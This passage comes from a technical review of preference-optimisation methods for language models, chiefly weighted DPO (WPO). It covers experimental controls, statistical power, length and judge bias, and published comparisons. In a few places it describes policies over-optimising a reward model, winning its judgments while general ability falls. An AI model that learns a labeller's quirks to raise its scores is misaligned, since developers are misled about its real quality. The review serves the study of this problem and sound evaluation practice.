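The comparison should also include a simple alternative to weighting, which is to train the model to imitate the preferred responses before preference optimisation. This reduces the distance between the model and the data without any weights, so a correction should have to beat it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats distribution shift as a setting to tune. It takes responses from the dataset, from the best and worst of the model's own samples, or from random pairs of its samples, and tests each source with and without the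 imitation step. In several of the paper's experiments, DPO did better with random pairs than with the best and worst samples. Random pairs also suit a test of IPO, whose proof needs independent draws.

Standard benchmarks should test general ability as well as preference. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models with online DPO. When a weak reward model was both labeller and judge, some models reached win rates above 90 per cent while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

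### Controls

Every version of the test needs a comparison with equal weights. Four further controls help to explain any gain.

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the real weights among the pairs in each batch | Uneven weights help, whichever pairs they favour |
| Give every pair in a batch the average of the real weights | The weights help by changing the size of the updates |
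| Use pairs sampled from the target distribution | The weights help even when there is nothing to correct |
| Use the same number of fresh pairs, without weights | The remaining shortfall comes from the old data |

Shuffling the weights preserves their average and spread but breaks their link with the responses. If shuffled weights help as much as real ones, the correction did not cause the gain. A second shuffle, only among pairs of similar length, preserves the link between weight and length. If the gain survives this shuffle but not the ordinary one, it probably comes from that link.

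Dividing the weights by their average in each batch keeps them from changing the overall learning rate. But it can also remove a real benefit, such as the early stopping that Nguyen and colleagues observed, which held the KL divergence at about 30. The control that gives every pair the batch's average weight reproduces this effect without favouring any pair. Comparing the models at the same KL divergence also tests whether the weights do more than stop training early.

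When the pairs are sampled from the target policy, exact weights all equal 1, so the corrected run should match the uncorrected run. One batch of samples is enough for this test if the target is fixed, as with the reference policy. If the target is the current policy, the test needs new samples at every update, because the weights move away from 1 as soon as the policy changes. WPO's weights vary even for the policy's own responses, so any gain from WPO on fresh on-policy data must come from something other than correcting the sampling distribution.

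Training on fresh pairs sampled from the target, with the same prompts, labeller and number of labels as the old data, shows how much a correction could gain. Suppose a model's win rate is 25 per cent with the old data, 27 per cent with the old data weighted and 33 per cent with the fresh data. The weights have recovered a quarter of the possible gain. If fresh data does no better than old data, as happened with Zephyr and Phi-2 in the first round of Sun and colleagues' experiments, we should not expect even a perfect correction to raise the score.

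Simple controls can also save a lot of compute. Oh and colleagues compared picking the most informative pairs for online DPO with picking pairs at random. Picking informative pairs gave no consistent gain in win rate, although each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

### Tuning every version equally

The best τ and learning rate may differ between weighted and unweighted training, so each version needs the same search over these two settings. The number of training steps also needs tuning, since Ackermann and colleagues found that both DPO and WPO got worse with longer training on summarisation. They reported their results after 100,000 samples.

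Trying more settings for the weighted version than for the unweighted one can make the correction appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose every setting is equally good and each measured win rate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of nine settings will look about 2.2 points better than it is. If the weighted version also has three possible caps on its weights, it has 27 settings, and the best will look about 3.0 points better than it is, an apparent gain of 0.8 points from the larger search alone. Training the chosen settings again with new seeds and scoring them on new prompts removes this advantage.

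It is also important to train the baselines rather than copy their scores. When Zhou and colleagues added WPO to other losses, their baseline scores for KTO and SimPO (a loss without a reference policy) were identical to those of models other teams had released. Differences in training could therefore explain part of the reported gains on those two losses.

### A design with 36 runs

A manageable experiment combines four losses (DPO, IPO, SPPO and KTO) with three weightings (equal, real and shuffled) and three seeds, for 36 runs. All runs use the same prompts and responses. SPPO may need extra win-rate estimates, but this does not invalidate the comparison, because each loss is compared with itself under different weightings.

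The main quantity to measure is the interaction between loss and weighting, which is how much more the real weights help one loss than another. Suppose IPO has a win rate of 28 per cent with real weights and 24 per cent with shuffled weights, while DPO has 24 and 23. The weights help IPO by 4 points and DPO by 1, so the interaction is 3 points. If the weights work by changing the opponent, they should help IPO and SPPO more than DPO and KTO, provided that the evaluation uses the new opponent. A general benefit, such as steadier training, could raise the win rates of all four by a similar amount.

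Zhou and colleagues report about 1.5 hours of training for Mistral-7B on eight H100 GPUs. If that is the time for one run, the 36 runs would take 54 hours. Trying three values of τ with three learning rates for each of the 12 combinations would add 108 tuning runs, or 162 hours. The developer could reduce this time by tuning on a smaller model, but the best settings might not carry over.

### How small an effect the runs can detect

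AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. A win rate of 25 per cent on 805 prompts has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 805) = 1.5 percentage points,

before any variation between training runs. If two models had independent errors of this size, their difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points. Comparing them prompt by prompt usually does better, because both tend to do well on the same prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this across many benchmarks and found a simple rule: the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. If the rule holds for win rates too, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

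Wang divides this error into two parts, one from the choice of prompts and one from the randomness of the model's responses. The second part is usually larger, and averaging several responses to each prompt reduces it. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the scores of two models tested separately must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many responses lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Repeating training with new seeds does not measure the error from the choice of prompts, because every run is tested on the same prompts.

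Variation between seeds depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports standard deviations from about 0.3 to 4.3 points for models fine-tuned on language-understanding tasks with five seeds each. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 0.3 to 0.5 points for DPO and a variant of it. Zhou and colleagues' standard deviations for length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were between 0.5 and 1.7 points.

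The next table assumes a standard deviation of 1.3 points between seeds and an error of 0.7 points from the choice of prompts in each comparison. The last column gives the true effect that a test at the usual 5 per cent level would detect 80 per cent of the time.

| Comparison | Standard error | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| One run against another | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Real against shuffled weights, one loss, three seeds | 1.3 | 3.6 |
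| Interaction between two losses, three seeds | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Interaction between two losses, ten seeds | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| IPO and SPPO together against DPO and KTO together, three seeds | 1.3 | 3.6 |

The 3-point interaction in the invented example would therefore have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.5 to 6.5, which includes zero. Combining the losses into two groups gives the same precision as running ten seeds for two losses, but takes 36 runs instead of 40, or 24 if only the shuffled and real weights are run. The developer must choose the groups before seeing the results.

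These figures also assume that the developer estimates the variation between seeds from all 12 combinations together, because three seeds alone give a poor estimate. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning, found gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points with three seeds. These gains are unusually consistent, but the 95 per cent interval for their average is still 1.64 to 4.65 points. Pooling the combinations gives a better estimate, but only if they vary by similar amounts. In one of Oh and colleagues' tests with Gemma-2B, the change in general ability had a standard deviation of 15.9 points with random pairs and 0.4 with selected ones, because some of the runs with random pairs collapsed.

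### Length bias

Judges often prefer longer responses, and weights can easily change the length of a model's responses, because exact weights vary most for long responses. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's responses if they were as long as its opponent's. This adjustment relies on a statistical model and may not remove all of the bias, so a report should also give the raw win rate and the average response length.

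Another simple check is to compare the win rates of two models only on prompts where their responses have similar lengths. If the gain disappears there, length probably explains much of it. These prompts may not be typical, and because there are fewer of them, the result will be less precise.

### Judge bias

A judge's mistakes can hide a real gain or create a false one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Applied to win rates, the sensitivity q₁ is the share of true wins that the judge recognises, and the specificity q₀ is the share of true losses that it recognises. If the true win rate is θ, the judge will on average report

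(q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀).

Suppose the judge correctly identifies 90 per cent of true wins (q₁ = 0.9) and 70 per cent of true losses (q₀ = 0.7). A true win rate of 25 per cent then appears as 45 per cent, and one of 30 per cent appears as 48 per cent, so a true gain of 5 points appears as 3. Suppose instead that two models both have a true win rate of 25 per cent, but the second writes in a style the judge favours, which lowers its q₀ to 0.67. The second model appears to win 47 per cent of the time, a false gain of about 2 points. The developer therefore has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

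Solving the formula for θ corrects the bias, but estimating q₀ and q₁ requires human labels. If humans label 100 true wins and 100 true losses, and the true win rate is 25 per cent, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, even with unlimited test prompts. Reducing the margin to 2 points would require more than 6,000 labels. A few hundred labels are enough to detect a badly biased judge, but not to confirm a gain of 3 points.

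Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to estimate the judge's average error. Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 3 points across all 805 prompts, but on a random subset with human labels, the human scores show a gain 2 points smaller than the judge's. The corrected gain is then 1 point. Arawjo warns against significance tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with humans. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

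Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can itself be biased if the labelled examples differ from the test examples. Their correction avoids this bias but can be less precise. Prediction-powered inference is simpler, and it is safe to use if one chooses the prompts for human labelling at random from the test set and labels the responses of every model being compared.

Human labels are too expensive for all 36 runs, so a second reward model is a useful check. It should have no role in labelling the data, choosing settings or stopping training, and should preferably be trained on different data. If the policy improves according to the original labeller but not the second model, this suggests that it has learned the labeller's quirks. Ackermann and colleagues could not detect this because each of their experiments used the same model to label the data and judge the results.

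## What have tests of sampling corrections found?

Most published tests of sampling corrections compare WPO with DPO. Zhou and colleagues, who developed WPO, found clear gains when the training responses came from other models. Independent comparisons have found smaller gains or none.

### The original WPO experiments

Zhou and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. For each model, they used the same learning rate for DPO and WPO, and they set τ to 0.01 throughout. They trained Mistral for one pass over the data and Llama-3 for two.

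They also built a mixed dataset, much as Rosset and colleagues did for DNO, with five responses per prompt from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The intervals are calculated from those standard deviations.

| Model and training pairs | DPO | WPO | Gain | 95% interval |
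|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20.6 (0.7) | 24.4 (1.4) | 3.8 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 28.2 (0.5) | 33.8 (1.3) | 5.6 | 4.0 to 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B, mixed | 37.9 (1.2) | 42.0 (1.7) | 4.1 | 1.9 to 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, mixed | 44.2 (1.2) | 45.8 (1.3) | 1.6 | −0.2 to 3.4 |

The first three gains are too large to be explained by chance variation between seeds. They would still be too large to be chance with an extra error of 0.7 points for the choice of prompts, the figure assumed in the earlier power calculations.

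A correction for the sampling distribution should help less when more of the responses come from the policy. With the mixed data, Llama-3's gain fell from 5.6 points to 1.6, as predicted, but Mistral's stayed at about 4 points.

Raw win rates rose more than length-controlled ones, so WPO probably made the responses longer as well as better. On UltraFeedback, Mistral's raw win rate rose from 18.6 to 23.7 per cent and Llama-3's from 24.0 to 31.0. On MT-Bench, average scores barely changed (7.36 to 7.37 for Mistral), but GPT-4 preferred the WPO model's answers to the DPO model's in about 60 per cent of direct comparisons.

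WPO's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning was slightly lower than DPO's. With either dataset, the gap was 0.2 to 0.3 points for Mistral and 1.4 points for Llama-3. The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama-3 scored 75.1 per cent after DPO on the mixed data and 66.7 after WPO. Zhou and colleagues give no spread for these tests.

They also trained Mistral for five passes over UltraFeedback. DPO's results fell sharply after the second pass, while WPO's stayed level. DPO's best result was below WPO's, so stopping DPO earlier would not have closed the gap. A higher τ or a lower learning rate for DPO might have closed it, since both methods used the same τ and learning rate in this test.

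WPO reached 48.6 per cent with Llama-3 after Zhou and colleagues added UltraFeedback pairs to the mixed data, and 76.7 per cent with the newer Gemma-2-9B. These are the highest scores in the paper, but it is hard to tell how much the weights contributed because Zhou and colleagues report no DPO result for either set-up.

### Which version of the weights worked best

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of the weights on Mistral and UltraFeedback.

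| Weights | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 20.6% | 50% |
| Length-normalised probability | 22.0% | 54.4% |
| Greedy alignment | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Sampled alignment | 24.4% | 60.1% |

They point out that the better versions also gave more even weights to the policy's own responses, as on-policy training would. But evenness alone cannot explain the ranking, because DPO weights every response equally and came last. The differences between versions adjacent in the ranking are also no larger than 1.4 points, WPO's standard deviation in the main experiment.

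These tests show that WPO's weights helped. But none of them includes shuffled weights, so they don't show that the weights helped by favouring responses the policy was likely to write.

### How much better is on-policy data?

WPO is designed to imitate on-policy training, so its value should depend on how much on-policy data would help. Early comparisons suggested that it helps a great deal. In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that online IPO generally beat offline IPO at the same KL divergence. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of that work, both kinds of training eventually over-optimised, but performance fell further in the offline runs, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference. Sun and colleagues report that the experiments and analysis in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, published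 the same year by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, also generally favoured methods that sample from the current policy.

Later results depend on the model. Zhou and colleagues trained with WPO on three kinds of data: UltraFeedback's pairs, pairs of the model's own responses, and the mixed pairs. Llama-3 did better with its own responses than with UltraFeedback's, while Mistral did slightly worse. Both did best with the mixed pairs. Zhou and colleagues attribute Mistral's result to the low quality of its responses, which gave it poor examples to imitate.

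*InCo-DPO* (2025) found the same division with a stronger source model. Training a Mistral base model with DPO on pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than training it on pairs of its own responses, which earned much lower rewards than Qwen's. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which already followed instructions well, on-policy pairs worked better.

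The gap can also grow over several rounds. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, Llama-3 scored about 6 points higher after one round of training on its own responses than after one round on UltraFeedback's. After two rounds of each, the gap was nearly 17 points (44.5 per cent against 27.8). A correction that reweights one fixed dataset has no new responses to learn from in the second round, so it would probably close less of this larger gap.

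Imitating on-policy training does not easily explain WPO's gain on Mistral. WPO raised the model's win rate by 3.8 points when training on UltraFeedback, but real on-policy data gave slightly worse results than UltraFeedback for this model. The weights may instead help by reducing the influence of responses to which the policy assigns very low probability, which could make training steadier even when on-policy responses are poor examples.

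The task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that on-policy data helps mainly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and makes little difference to open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Its DPO experiments support this, and it notes that Tang and colleagues found their smallest gap on general chatbot questions. But Sun and colleagues found their large gap for Llama-3 on AlpacaEval, which consists mostly of open-ended instructions, so the division cannot be strict.

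In summarisation experiments, Ackermann and colleagues found that the ranking of methods also depended on the amount of labelled preference data. DPO and WPO did better than reinforcement learning with small datasets and worse with large ones. This comparison changes the algorithm as well as the source of the responses, so it does not isolate the effect of on-policy sampling.

### The dispreferred response matters more

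In the one-sided test described earlier, most of WPO's benefit came from the weight on the dispreferred response, for both Mistral and Llama-3. An intuitive explanation is that lowering the probability of a response the policy would never write achieves little, whereas lowering the probability of one of its typical mistakes changes its behaviour. A preferred response can be useful even if the policy is unlikely to write it, because it may contain something new.

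This would also help to explain why the mixed data worked, since GPT-4 Turbo could supply good responses and the policy its own mistakes. However, one-sided weights also change the preferences the loss measures, as the earlier derivation showed, and that effect alone would favour weighting the dispreferred response. Sampling fresh dispreferred responses while keeping the preferred ones fixed would be a cleaner test, because it needs no weights.

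### WPO with IPO, SimPO and KTO

Zhou and colleagues also added their weights to three other losses, including SimPO and KTO, using Mistral and UltraFeedback. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, and trains the model to score the preferred response above the rejected one by a set margin. KTO trains on single responses labelled good or bad.

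| Loss | Without weights | With weights | Gain | Gain in raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.6% | 24.4% | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| IPO | 25.0% | 29.4% | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 21.9% | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| KTO | 14.9% | 21.1% | 6.2 | 8.0 |

Every result improved, but only the DPO row includes a measure of spread. Most of SimPO's gain disappears after adjusting for length. The SimPO and KTO baselines match other teams' released models, so KTO's gain of 6.2 points, the largest in the table, may be partly due to differences in training.

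The IPO result is the most relevant to the theory, since importance weights should change IPO's opponent. Its gain was only 0.6 points larger than DPO's, which is well within the variation between seeds. This is not evidence against the theory, because WPO's weights barely change the opponent. AlpacaEval also measures wins against GPT-4 Turbo, so a policy that learned to beat its own responses would not necessarily score higher.

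IPO without weights also scored slightly higher than DPO with them, so on this benchmark changing the loss helped as much as adding the correction. IPO may not outperform DPO in general, because an independent comparison on the same dataset found that DPO did better.

### Independent comparisons on text

That comparison comes from *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes limiting how training can change a model's weights. WPO is one of its baselines. The paper's Mistral-7B experiment resembles the original one, with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4.

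| Model and benchmark | DPO | WPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.7% | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 14.7% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 14.8% | 20.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, Arena-Hard | 11.2% | 13.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, MT-Bench | 15.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |

WPO was never worse than DPO here, but on AlpacaEval it gained 1 point for Mistral instead of 3.8, and nothing for Llama-2. In a separate experiment, Llama-3-8B, first trained to answer commonsense questions, scored 11.6 per cent with DPO and 13.5 per cent with WPO. The paper does not report the spread across seeds. On AlpacaEval, responses were on average 12 per cent longer with WPO than with DPO for Mistral and 8 per cent longer for Llama-2, which supports the suspicion that WPO makes models wordier.

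Ackermann and colleagues compared DPO and WPO on data generated by the starting model, so the source was known. They measured win rates against reference responses, using a large reward model as the judge.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia-1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | +3.3 |
| Summarisation, Pythia-2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | −0.3 |
| Summarisation, Pythia-6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | +1.2 |
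| Summarisation, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | +1.0 |
| Chatbot, Pythia-1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | −1.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | −3.1 |

The differences average 0.1 points. Only the first row has more than one seed, and its three seeds give a 95 per cent interval of about −2 to 8 points for the difference. These data begin on-policy, so WPO had less to correct than with UltraFeedback, and a small effect is unsurprising. Still, the result suggests that WPO does not improve on DPO for every source of data.

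Both papers used WPO as a baseline for their own methods, so there was less reason to tune it carefully. The original experiments are biased in WPO's favour, because WPO was the method being proposed.

### A test on speech

The October 2026 study *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* tested WPO on models that generate speech as a sequence of tokens. In each pair, the preferred speech came from an "expert", either a human recording or the larger model Qwen3-TTS, and the dispreferred speech came from the model itself before its preference training. This is the structure that the one-sided test supports. The study measured word error rate, the percentage of words that a speech recogniser got wrong, so lower is better. The table gives results on the LibriTTS test set with τ = 0.1.

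| Model and source of preferred speech | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87% | 4.59% | 4.81% |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87% | 3.27% | 3.22% |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50% | 18.12% | 13.03% |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50% | 7.54% | 7.59% |

The choice of expert mattered far more than WPO's weights. Using human recordings as the expert made both models less intelligible, while using synthetic speech made them more intelligible. WPO greatly reduced the loss of intelligibility in one case, but otherwise differed little from DPO.

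The study also changed the training data directly to bring it closer to the model's own output. In the first of two phases, the preferred response began with the expert's speech and the model completed it. The second phase used the expert's complete speech as the preferred response, with new dispreferred responses from the partly trained model. Across both training routes and two test sets, WPO had a lower error rate than DPO in 7 of 16 comparisons.

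This two-phase route helped when the preferred speech came from recordings. When it came from Qwen3-TTS, however, the route raised CosyVoice's error rate on LibriTTS from 3.27 to 4.27 per cent for DPO and from 3.22 to 4.29 per cent for WPO. On a shared set of 1,000 utterances, the second phase added about 1 percentage point to the error rate with either loss, and the 95 per cent intervals excluded zero. Penalising fresh responses from an already improved model may have undone some of what it had learned. That would be a reason not to always refresh the dispreferred responses, but the cause is uncertain because the preferred responses also changed and the optimiser restarted.

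Other measurements suggest that WPO simply moves the model less. With Qwen3-TTS as the expert and no first phase, CosyVoice's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on its own earlier speech, was 0.51 per token after WPO and 0.64 after DPO. WPO was still unstable when the study lowered τ to 0.01 and used recordings as the preferred speech. CosyVoice's error rate rose to 25.6 per cent with WPO and 29.8 per cent with DPO. It stayed below 4 per cent with two losses that score the preferred and dispreferred responses separately.

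The comparison is less informative about WPO because every loss also had a second weight, 4s(1 − s), where s is the preferred response's average token probability divided by that of the model's own response, capped at 1. This weight is zero when the preferred response is at least as likely as the model's own, so it removes pairs that WPO would emphasise. In a separate test, DPO's error rate was 4.3 per cent with the second weight and 4.1 per cent without it. All the comparisons between DPO and WPO are point estimates.

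### Exact weights and SPPO

Tests of full importance weights are rarer. The main test for a preference loss compares DPO with a clipped, importance-weighted version by Nguyen and colleagues, which had a win rate in dialogue 2.9 points higher when GPT-4 was the judge. With a reward model as the judge, the weighted version scored 84.6 per cent and DPO 81.8. The gain is larger than the variation across three seeds, but GPT-4 judged only 256 prompts, and a win rate of 74 per cent on that many has a standard error of 2.7 points. Scores can also differ widely between the two judges, as with a length-penalised version of DPO that scored 83.9 per cent with the reward model and 58.0 with GPT-4.

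Those weights are not exact on the dialogue data either, because Anthropic's models wrote the responses. Nguyen and colleagues also define a weighted IPO loss, but their reported results are for DPO. The prediction that exact weights change IPO's opponent has therefore still not been tested directly on a language model.

No published test of a weighted SPPO loss seems to exist, and the three corrections derived earlier for SPPO remain untested. The closest work, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), is theoretical. It shows that one round of SPPO matches a more general method, which fits log-ratios to rewards, if the reward is the win rate and both methods use the same samples and weights. The match does not extend to later rounds, because SPPO's opponent changes with the policy while the reward from an automatic checker does not. According to the paper, SPPO's convergence guarantee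 also does not automatically cover training on responses from older versions of the policy.
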